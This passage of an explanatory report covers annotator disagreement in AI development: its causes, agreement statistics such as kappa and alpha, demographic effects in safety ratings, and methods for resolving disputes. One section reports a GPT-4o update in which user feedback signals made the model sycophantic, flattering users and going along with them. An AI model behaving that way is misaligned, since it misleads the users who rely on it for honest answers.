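# How AI developers document and account for disagreement among annotators, stakeholders and evaluators

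## Where disagreement arises in AI development

AI developers rely on people to label the data a model learns from, write the rules it should follow and judge whether it is ready for release, and these people often disagree. Suppose a company shows an online comment to five annotators, the people who label data. Three find the comment acceptable and two find it toxic. The company goes with the majority and lists the comment as "not toxic" in its published dataset. Anyone who uses the dataset to train or test a model cannot see that two of the five annotators found the comment toxic.

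Researchers call combining five annotators' answers into one label aggregation, and they call the separate answers annotator-level labels. A similar case is a collection of about two million comments from a public competition on detecting toxic comments, run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, its description page on the data- and model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a toxicity score from 0 to 1 for each comment. The competition counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic, so a comment that two in five annotators call toxic scores 0.4 and counts as non-toxic.

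### Who can disagree at each step

Disagreement starts before anyone labels data, when a team defines the task. A bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people must turn "creditworthy" into something a model can predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of predicting the probability that a borrower misses a payment. Managers, data scientists and borrowers can disagree about whether that probability is a good measure of creditworthiness, and about which facts the model may use to predict it. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to describe how such choices are made. They found that some formulations prevail in practice even when alternatives seem ethically preferable. Teams don't usually vote at this step, so there are no minority labels to record the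 views they reject.

During labelling, annotators disagree about individual items. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect mark each comment as sexist or not. The three annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. They also differed in how readily they used the label. Among the annotators of the Moroccan comments, one marked 33% as sexist and another marked 55%.

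Developers of language models then collect preferences by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Raters can disagree about accuracy, length or tone, and users can want something different from what the model's designers want. OpenAI ran into such a conflict in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals, the scores that guide training. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and go along with them.

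Disagreement over the rules for a model's behaviour can come from a wider group, because anyone with an interest in how the system behaves is a stakeholder. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted changes where they did not.

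During testing, evaluators (the people, organisations or AI models that judge a trained model) can disagree about whether an output is acceptable and about what went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers disagreement among annotators over why a group of AI agents failed at a task, a technical question on which personal taste has little bearing.

Finally, people disagree about whether to release a model. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, while its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the trial, launched the update, began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch the wrong decision. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described a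 larger dispute under way in November 2026. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, she reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to release their strongest models, keep them for internal use or stop training new ones. Her sources are anonymous, so it is unknown how many people held each view.

### Why people disagree

Developers can't tell from a three-to-two split alone why people disagreed. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on language data, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. Separating four causes helps a developer decide what to do about a split.

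Some disagreement comes from mistakes. Annotators misread, get tired and click the wrong button, and some rush because they earn more that way. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Careful recruitment can reduce this inconsistency. When Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated earlier comments in later sessions, annotators gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time. If each annotator made random errors at the rate this suggests, three annotators would split on about a tenth of the comments, but they split on a third. The annotators also scored 98.3% on hidden test items with known answers, but those items were clear cases, so the score doesn't measure how careful they were with borderline comments.

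When instructions are unclear, two careful annotators can interpret the same task differently without noticing. For example, annotators sorting photographs may disagree about whether to label a photo "bird" if it shows a picture of a bird rather than a live one. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), underspecified guidelines are in many cases a flaw in task design that clearer instructions can fix.

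**Ambiguous items** have more than one reasonable reading even when the instructions are clear. The same work gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the example, a speaker believes that a report shows a very productive and successful year, and annotators must decide whether it follows that, according to the report, success requires productivity. Their answers differ depending on how plausible they find the link between productivity and success.

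Annotators may disagree because they know or care about different things. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes Venezuelan image labellers whose apparent errors arose because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. Demographic groups account for only part of such differences. In hate speech research that the paper reviews, an annotator's race helped to predict disagreement, but gender and education did not. Disagreement was also much easier to predict from how much annotators used social media and whether they thought toxic content was a problem at all.

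Disagreement in one dataset can have several causes, and their remedies differ. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) recommends better guidelines when categories overlap and a new annotation procedure when the task design is too restrictive. When answers vary with annotators' social position, it recommends modelling the full range of answers. A developer who misjudges the cause will waste effort, because rewording the guidelines won't settle a real conflict of values, and carefully recording the answers to a confusing question mostly captures annotators' confusion.

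In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) propose a check to run before finalizing labels. They tried it on sentences from commercial documents, which experts wanted to sort by the kind of persuasive value each expressed, such as cost savings, brand appeal or safety. The experts broke three categories down into nine yes-or-no questions, and several annotators answered every question for every sentence. For each question, the researchers measured how often votes split on the sentences that had received yes votes. They also counted how often a single sentence received yes votes on questions from different categories.

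The splits clustered in a few of the nine questions. Nearly half of the sentences that triggered any category triggered more than one, although the task allowed only one answer. A majority vote would have hidden this fault in the categories and made it look like carelessness. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that vote counts alone cannot show whether a question that keeps splitting votes is badly worded or touches on something about which people legitimately differ.

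### Applying a standard or reporting a judgement

Whether disagreement among annotators is a problem also depends on what the developer asked them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of request. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one given standard, whatever they think of it. A social media company needs this when it trains a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own judgement, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey.

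If the annotators who split three to two on the comment were applying a written policy, either at least two of them misapplied it or the policy did not cover the case, and someone should find out which. If they were giving their own opinions, the split may be what the developer wanted to learn.

| Cause of the split | If annotators apply a given standard | If annotators report their own judgement |
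|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An error to correct | An error too, but hard to tell from a sincere minority view |
| Unclear instructions | The guidelines need work | Annotators may have answered different questions, so their answers are hard to compare |
| Ambiguous item | The guidelines need a rule for such cases | A finding about the item |
| Different knowledge or values | Personal views have entered where the standard should decide, or the standard has a gap | The information the developer wanted |

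To compare descriptive and prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech. Average agreement was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group.

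The control group's results matter most for practice because many projects give annotators little more than the short definition this group received. Although its members nominally had a standard to apply, they agreed no more often than people who were giving their opinions, and the posts that caused disagreement did not differ systematically between the two groups. The definition therefore did little to replace personal judgement. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets built this way neither survey opinion properly nor apply one view consistently.

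Both approaches have drawbacks. Prescriptive annotation needs detailed guidelines, which are hard to write and still leave gaps that annotators fill with their own views. A set of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Someone must also choose which standard to impose, so much of the disagreement moves from the annotators to whoever writes the policy. Descriptive annotation needs a great many annotators to represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples.

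### From noise to perspectivism

For decades, most researchers treated disagreement as noise. Later work on crowdsourced labels built on a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that every item has one true but hidden label and that every annotator has a characteristic pattern of errors, and it estimates both from the answers. Because a model of this kind does not allow an item to be ambiguous, it treats disagreement as evidence of unreliable annotators, as Xu and Jurgens point out.

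In 2015, Aroyo and Welty challenged the idea of a single truth, arguing that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people kept disagreeing about natural language inference as more ratings were collected, and that noise alone could not explain the disagreement. By 2021, Basile and colleagues were writing about a "perspectivist turn", and in 2023 Cabitza and colleagues formally stated perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators can carry information and that datasets should keep them. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which preserves the separate labels, from strong perspectivism, which also uses them to train and evaluate models.

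If the average answer counts as the truth, an annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. Fleisig and colleagues argue that practitioners go on to treat such an annotator as biased in the everyday sense of prejudiced. But an annotator who belongs to the community that a comment attacks may differ from the average because she understands the comment better, in which case the average answer may be the prejudiced one.

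Perspectivist datasets keep every annotator's answer, including careless ones, so their makers need some test of quality other than agreement. One option is to include items so clear that no reasonable person could dispute them, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did. Fleisig and colleagues note that most perspectivist work still scores its models against averaged labels, which undercuts the reason for keeping individual labels.

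Some researchers raise a more basic objection, that disagreement is mainly a symptom of a badly specified task. Rair and colleagues observe that methods for learning from disagreement typically assume the categories are sound and never test them. Both camps can accept that some disagreement is legitimate, but they differ over what a developer should suspect first. The Twitter experiment offers some support for each side. Detailed guidelines cut disagreement from more than a quarter to about 6%. But they did so by getting annotators to apply one view of hate speech consistently, and the result does not show that the annotators came to share that view or that it was the right one.

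### Perspectival homogenization

The debate over labels recurs at every other step of development. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for the risk that part of the process suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. A developer can exclude a view entirely, as a majority vote does with the two objections in the opening case, or reduce its influence, for instance with a weighted average in which the minority's numbers barely change the result. Recruitment choices can have the same effect before anyone has given an answer.

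Fazelpour and Fleisher divide any such task into three stages. Before the task starts, the developer decides whether disagreement could be useful and whose views to seek. During the task, the developer decides whether participants work alone or talk to each other, and whether they give reasons. Afterwards, the developer considers how to record the disagreement and what others can learn from it. The stages depend on each other. For example, if no participant has the relevant knowledge, no later method of combining answers can supply it.

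Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that disagreement matters on factual questions, not only on questions of taste or politics, because hard factual tasks often need knowledge that only a few people have. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices that a model's output creates a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues do not know about those datasets and see no problem. Where a right answer exists, a developer may be inclined to treat dissent as error and average it away, but in this case a majority vote would discard the correct answer.

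Disagreement is also evidence of how far to trust a result, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. If annotators often split on a certain kind of post, users should have less confidence in a classifier trained on those labels. The Arabic data fit this argument. The strongest models that Bazaid and Zubiaga tested were wrong on 30–45% of the comments that divided the annotators and on 9–23% of the rest. Some of that gap arises because the models were scored against the majority label, so a model that agreed with the one dissenter out of three was counted as wrong.

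Fazelpour and Fleisher see limits to the value of dissent. They expect social and cultural diversity to add little in routine work, and they accept that debate takes time and causes friction. They also warn against assuming that every member of a marginalised group has special insight, because they think such insight comes from shared reflection and experience of resisting a particular injustice. Their argument draws more on philosophy, psychology and research on organisations than on trials of annotation. Many of the benefits they describe also require people to exchange reasons, but annotators usually work alone. Keeping each annotator's labels would preserve evidence of disagreement without producing that exchange.

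Much therefore depends on what "relevant" and "without good reason" mean. A company that has its annotators follow a written policy deliberately sets aside their personal views. That can be justified, but only by how the company arrived at the policy and who had a say in it.

### Handling disagreement and recording it

In the case of the five annotators, whether a majority vote was a sound way to settle the label is a separate question from whether anybody outside the company could find out that a vote took place, and a developer can do well on one and badly on the other.

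The earlier Arabic datasets that Bazaid and Zubiaga compare with their own handled disagreement in different ways. Three annotators labelled each of the 6,550 tweets in Let-Mi, but their individual labels were not kept. Guellil and colleagues, who worked with Algerian comments, kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. This rule is drastic, but it is at least documented, so readers can take it into account.

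The toxicity score in Jigsaw's comment dataset preserves the proportion of annotators who objected, so users don't have to adopt the competition's cutoff of 0.5. But on the dataset's Hugging Face page, which an outside contributor added, the entries for the annotation process and the annotators contain only a placeholder asking for more information. Jigsaw later published the individual annotations. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* quotes Jigsaw's researchers inviting others to explore open questions, including whether to give more weight to annotators with relevant expertise or background.

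## Measuring disagreement between annotators

Dataset developers often summarize thousands of individual answers, such as those Jigsaw released, in a single inter-annotator agreement score, which measures how often annotators gave the same answer. A low score can be a sign that a task isn't working. But two datasets can have the same score even if annotators made occasional mistakes in one and a minority consistently judged items differently in the other.

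### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose five annotators judge whether ten comments are toxic. All five call four comments toxic and three not toxic. The remaining three comments each get two votes for "toxic" and three for "not toxic".

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which annotators give the same answer. With more than two annotators, there are two ways to count it. Suppose five annotators label ten comments, agreeing unanimously on seven and splitting three to two in favor of "not toxic" on the other three. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the items on which all annotators agree, which gives 70%. The alternative is to average over pairs of annotators. Five people form ten pairs, all of which agree on a unanimous comment. On a split comment, one pair agrees on "toxic" and three pairs agree on "not toxic", so four pairs in ten agree. The average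 is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.82, or 82%. A developer who reports "agreement" without saying how they counted it could mean either figure.

Both figures include agreement by luck. Two people who answered "toxic" or "not toxic" by flipping a coin would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960 for two annotators who label the same items, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

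Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at their usual rate without looking at the comments. If one annotator calls 40% of comments toxic and another calls 70% toxic, Pₑ is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Fleiss' kappa (1971) extends the idea to more than two annotators, as long as every item has the same number of labels. The formula is the same, but Pₒ is the average agreement over pairs of annotators and Pₑ comes from everyone's pooled labels. The five annotators gave 26 "toxic" labels and 24 "not toxic" labels, so Pₑ is 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, which means the annotators achieved 64% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

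Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 50 would differ, which is 2 × 26 × 24 / (50 × 49) = 0.51. Alpha is therefore 0.65. It is slightly higher than kappa because the labels are drawn without replacement, and the gap shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows.

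Alpha is more flexible than either kappa. It works when some answers are missing, as often happens in crowdsourcing, where each person labels only part of the data. It also suits rating scales, because a developer can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, says that a weighted version of Cohen's kappa gives similar partial credit for near misses when there are only two annotators.

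### What a single score hides

The table below shows two ways the annotators could have split on the three comments. In one dataset, the two annotators who chose "toxic" change from comment to comment, while in the other they are always D and E.

| | Pair changes | Always D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Who says "toxic" on the three split comments | A and B; C and D; A and E | D and E; D and E; D and E |
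| Average agreement over pairs | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Agreement with the majority label: A | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with the majority label: B and C | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement with the majority label: D and E | 90% | 70% |
| Agreement among A, B and C | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Agreement between D and E | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Agreement across the two groups | 0.83 | 0.70 |
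| Entropy of each split comment | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha depend on how many annotators gave each answer, not on who they were. A reader therefore can't tell from a kappa of 0.64 alone whether the disagreement comes from scattered errors or from a minority with a consistently different view.

Each annotator's rate of agreement with the final label distinguishes the two cases. When D and E are always the dissenting pair, they match the majority on only 70% of comments, while everyone else matches it on all of them. This measure slightly overstates agreement because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. It also can't show whether D and E are careless or think differently.

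Measuring agreement within and between groups helps answer that question. D and E agree with each other on every comment, which two careless annotators would be unlikely to do. Their agreement is evidence of consistency but not of insight, since they may both have misread an instruction in the same way.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) turns this comparison into a group association index. The index divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone outside it, with both corrected for chance. A value of 1 means members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. For D and E, the index is 2.25 when they are always the dissenting pair and 0.93 when the dissenting pair varies.

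Entropy measures how evenly the answers to one item are spread. It is calculated by multiplying each answer's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adding up the results and dropping the minus sign. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 when all annotators agree to 1 when they split evenly, and a two-to-three split scores 0.97. A developer can use entropy to identify which comments to reread. However, entropy is the same in both datasets, so the developer also needs to report a measure that tracks individual annotators.

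Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether a group pattern could be luck by shuffling the annotators' demographic profiles many times and recalculating the index. If shuffled groups rarely produce a value as extreme as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test can't rule out chance with five annotators, because there are only ten ways to choose two people from five. One shuffle in ten would pick out D and E again, well above the usual 5% limit. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) say in *DICES Dataset* that studies of group differences need far more people than the three to five per conversation that most annotation tasks use.

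### Group differences in safety ratings

For one part of the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each annotator answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" made that annotator's overall rating "unsafe".

The researchers then removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. A quality check can therefore change whose views a dataset contains, even if every removal is justified.

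The remaining 104 annotators rated conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time. Their majority verdict differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. The expert rated the conversation unsafe and the majority rated it safe in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%.

Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for group patterns in these ratings. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but combinations of race and gender did. Alpha was 0.073 among Asian women, 0.114 among white women, 0.218 among white men and 0.238 among Latine women. White men had the highest group association index, 1.26, the only one that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. They agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe".

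These groups were very small (nine white men, nine Asian women and twelve Latine women), so one or two unusual people could shift a group's score considerably. The study is better evidence that group patterns can exist than of these groups' views.

A larger study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), found modest differences between demographic groups. The researchers recruited 637 annotators across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Every image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the combinations. When annotators rated how harmful they personally found an image, a woman's score was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black annotators compared with white ones, and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. The gender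 and ethnic gaps narrowed when annotators judged how harmful other people would find the image.

Overall agreement in this study was 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale. The score was low partly because the researchers deliberately favoured images that trained annotators had already disagreed on. The study's participants would probably have agreed more on a random sample.

### How much demographics explain

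Groups of annotators can differ on average even when group membership explains little of the variation between individuals. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) measured how much it explains in eight safety datasets. They modelled each rating as the sum of an item effect, an annotator effect and a remainder, then checked how much the variation between annotators fell when they added group information. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced it by 5.25% on average. Adding the annotator's cultural zone instead, a grouping of countries with similar values, reduced it by 5.08%. Most of the stable variation in how strictly annotators rate is therefore between people in the same group.

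Small average effects can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues also divided annotators into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that only one group would probably judge unsafe. In most of the datasets they could test, these made up about 10% of items, and a developer who left out that one group would label them safe. The estimate is rough, because a group needed only three annotators to count, and the share fell to about 3% under a stricter criterion.

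Researchers can also test how much demographics matter by checking whether they help predict a person's answers. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five tasks, including offensiveness and chatbot safety. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat. Giving it an identification number, which let it learn each person's habits, improved them much more. For annotators the model had not seen in training, demographics barely helped. The earlier gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits, which let the model identify them individually.

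*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) grouped 5,002 annotators by one attribute at a time and found that the real groups predicted their 111,780 toxicity ratings no better than randomly shuffled groups. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) argues against using single attributes and reports that richer combinations contribute substantially. That is plausible, but a richer combination is also more likely to single out one person, so the convincing test is whether it predicts the ratings of people who were not in the training data.

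Some disagreement between studies comes from how they handle multiple ratings from the same person. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analysed 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people. On a five-point scale, Black annotators' ratings were about 0.6 points higher than those of Hispanic or Latino annotators, after controlling for the comment. Each person supplied about 50 ratings, so if a few members of a group happen to be strict, their ratings can look like strong evidence about the whole group.

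*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed these ratings with a separate term for each annotator's general strictness and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. The remaining effects were interactions between people and texts. For example, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. The method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones.

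Maurer and colleagues also tested how well such findings hold for new people. They split the annotators of another dataset into two similar samples that had rated the same comments, and only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. A developer who recruits a few members of a group can't assume that they represent the rest of it. Xu and Jurgens likewise warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average.

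### When one answer is rare

Chance correction can produce a low score despite high agreement when almost every item has the same label. Suppose two annotators read 100 comments and each marks five as toxic, but they both mark only two of the same comments. They agree on 94 comments. Because both nearly always say "not toxic", expected agreement is 0.905, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.37. If each had marked 50 comments as toxic and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would have been 0.88.

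Researchers call this the kappa paradox. Scores also become unstable because they depend on so few items. If the annotators had agreed on three toxic comments instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.58.

James describes Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare answers. In this example AC1 is 0.93, which seems more reasonable given the 94% agreement but hides the disagreement about toxic comments. Of the eight comments that at least one annotator marked as toxic, both marked only two. For a developer who wants to train a toxicity filter, kappa's low score is therefore the more useful warning. The best remedy is to report agreement on the rare label separately, rather than look for a coefficient that gives a higher score.

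Less extreme imbalances may also lower alpha. Prabhakaran and colleagues found alpha values around 0.2 in the DICES data, where "safe" ratings outnumbered "unsafe" ones by about two to one. Measures based on the most popular answer showed much higher agreement, and the researchers suggest that alpha may overcorrect for the imbalance.

### Why thresholds are disputed

Many researchers compare their agreement score with a fixed scale, but the scales conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats values above 0.6 as acceptable, so the ten-comment example passes with 0.64. On the scale in *NepEMO* (2025), which presents a dataset of emotions in Nepali Reddit posts, the same score would be "good". *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents* (2025) cites one standard that rates anything from 0.4 to 0.75 as fair to good and another, from Krippendorff, that discards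 anything below 0.67, which would include the example.

James notes that the best-known scale for interpreting agreement scores, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, has never been universally accepted. He reports that Wong and colleagues proposed replacing fixed cutoffs with benchmarks obtained by repeating the annotation. This makes sense because a score depends on the items, the number of possible answers and how common each answer is, as well as on how careful the annotators are.

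The right level of agreement also depends on how the developer will use the data. In the offensiveness study with 262 annotators, alpha was only 0.29, yet the average rating for each comment correlated at 0.67 with scores from an earlier dataset. Individuals disagreed a great deal, but their averages were fairly stable. A developer who needs only the averages can tolerate a lower alpha than one who relies on individual ratings.

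A high agreement score does not prove that the labels are right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers sorted television programmes by level of violence. They worked hard to make their annotators agree and succeeded, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same class as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

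The one advantage of thresholds is that they make low scores harder to explain away. *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.61, calls it "low or moderate" and argues that it reflects a complex and subjective task rather than poor data. That may be true, since all the annotators held advanced degrees. But vague categories would also lower alpha, so readers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. A developer who attributes a low score to subjectivity should show which items caused the disagreement and how the annotators interpreted them.

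### The figures a reader needs

Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, advise developers to look for systematic disagreement between social groups and to consider publishing individual answers alongside the final labels. Readers can use those answers to calculate most agreement measures themselves. James recommends reporting a coefficient, a confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) and how widely the answers are spread. The interval matters in the ten-comment example because a different result on one comment would change kappa. It would have been 0.76 if the annotators had agreed that one of the split comments was not toxic, and 0.51 if they had instead split on one of the unanimous "not toxic" comments.

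At a minimum, a reader needs:

- the number of items, annotators and answers per item, and how many annotators the developer removed and why
- how often annotators chose each answer, and their percentage agreement, including how the developer counted it
- the name and value of the chance-corrected coefficient, with a confidence interval
- how many items were unanimous and how the others split, or the entropy of each item
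- each annotator's agreement with the final label, under a code instead of a name
- agreement within and between any groups that matter for the task, with the size of each group

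## Resolving or keeping disagreement in labels

Most training methods require one label per item, so developers usually resolve disagreements among annotators by clarifying the task, holding a discussion, asking an expert or counting votes. They can also keep the differing labels, or train a model to predict each annotator's label. Every option discards some information, and outsiders can check the result only if the developer records certain details.

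| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What disappears | What others need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the guidelines and relabelling | Disputed items and the reasons for the splits | New guidelines and new labels | The first round of answers, unless the developer keeps them | Both versions of the guidelines and both rounds of labels |
| Discussion to consensus | Independent answers and annotators' reasons | One agreed label | The dissent, and whether people changed their minds or gave way | Answers before and after the discussion, with the reason for each change |
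| Expert adjudication | Conflicting answers and the evidence behind them | One label chosen by the expert | The views the expert rejects | The original answers, who adjudicated, what they saw and why they decided as they did |
| Majority vote | All answers | The most common answer | The size and make-up of the minority | Vote counts and the rule for ties |
| Weighting by estimated reliability | All answers, with a code for each annotator | A probability for each possible label | Consistent minority views, which count as errors | Individual answers, software settings and estimated error rates |
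| Soft labels | All answers | The share of annotators who gave each answer | Who gave which answer | The number of answers per item and how the developer recruited annotators |
| Models that predict each annotator | All answers, with a code for each annotator | A predicted answer for each annotator | Annotators' reasons, and any change in their views since labelling | The number of answers from each annotator and the model's error for each |
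| Jury learning | All answers, with annotators' codes and characteristics | The predicted verdict of a chosen group | The views of people without a seat | The jury's make-up, who chose it and how often similar juries would decide differently |

### Clarifying the task and discussing disputes

*Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, 2021) describes a procedure that combines rewriting the guidelines with discussion. Researchers define the task, write guidelines and make sure annotators agree on what the key concepts mean. Annotators then label alone and compare their answers.

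For each disagreement, the team looks for one of five causes: an unclear task or guideline, unequal background knowledge, an annotator who treated two equivalent items differently, competing interpretations of the item, or a slip. The team only has to correct a slip, but it has to rewrite an unclear guideline. After a major rewrite, the annotators may have to relabel everything, including items they agreed on, because two people can choose the same label while using different definitions, and that label may not fit the new guidelines.

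Oortwijn and colleagues describe two teams that used the procedure. One scored paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for evidence of his views on knowledge. Kappa rose from about 0.65 to 1 after the team resolved every dispute. For example, the annotators had disagreed about paragraphs in which Quine only described other philosophers' views, so they added a rule that such paragraphs don't count as evidence.

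The other team answered questions about the methods used in a philosophy journal's articles. Kappa was about 0.71 overall but only 0.45 on two questions about "wide-scope claims", a term the team hadn't defined beforehand. The annotators attributed 62% of their disagreements to inconsistent labelling, 21% to an unclear task or guidelines, 10% to differences in expertise and 7% to slips.

A kappa of 1 after discussion doesn't show why annotators changed their answers. A junior annotator may have given way to a senior one, and the final labels would look the same as if she had been persuaded. Readers therefore also need the answers from before the discussion. The procedure suits small teams better than large crowds, and Oortwijn and colleagues accept that crowdsourcing platforms offer little room for such discussion.

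### Expert adjudication

Oortwijn and colleagues advise against letting one person settle disputes between annotators, because a forced decision hides the fault in the task that caused the disagreement. But specialists may not have time to discuss every item. If an adjudicator decides instead, they can make the fault easier to see by recording why the annotators disagreed.

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. To create reference answers, two oncologists independently answered five questions about each of 100 patients, using the medical records. They agreed on 326 of the 500 answers. The researchers excluded another 29 cases in which both oncologists declined to answer.

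A senior haematologist reviewed the remaining cases, with both answers side by side along with any evidence and comments the oncologists had supplied. The haematologist could choose either answer or give a third, and declined to answer in two cases. That left 143 adjudicated cases, most of which the haematologist sorted into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent answers | Same clinical meaning, different wording or format | 56 (39.2%) |
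| Clinically insignificant | One oncologist made an error or omission that would not change a clinical decision | 52 (36.4%) |
| Clinically significant | The oncologists reached different conclusions, with different implications for treatment | 12 (8.4%) |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | The record was unclear or the question had more than one defensible reading | 10 (7.0%) |
| Different level of detail | Both were right, but one answer was more detailed | 5 (3.5%) |

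In the other eight cases only one oncologist had answered. The haematologist checked those answers but did not assign them a category.

The categories make the record far more useful than an agreement rate. The haematologist found only 12 cases in which the disagreement could have affected treatment, whereas the 65% direct agreement rate alone would suggest that specialists often disagree about their patients. The categories also help identify remedies. A stricter answer format would prevent many of the equivalent answers from counting as disagreements, and the ambiguous questions need rewriting.

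The weakness of this approach is that it depends on one person. The same haematologist led the writing of the questions, trained the oncologists and settled their disputes. The haematologist later reviewed 115 cases in which the AI system's answer differed from the reference answer, and judged the reference wrong in 11 and both answers defensible in 39. A second oncologist independently sorted 46 of these cases and mostly agreed (kappa 0.67), but that check did not cover the original disputes between oncologists.

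### Counting and weighting votes

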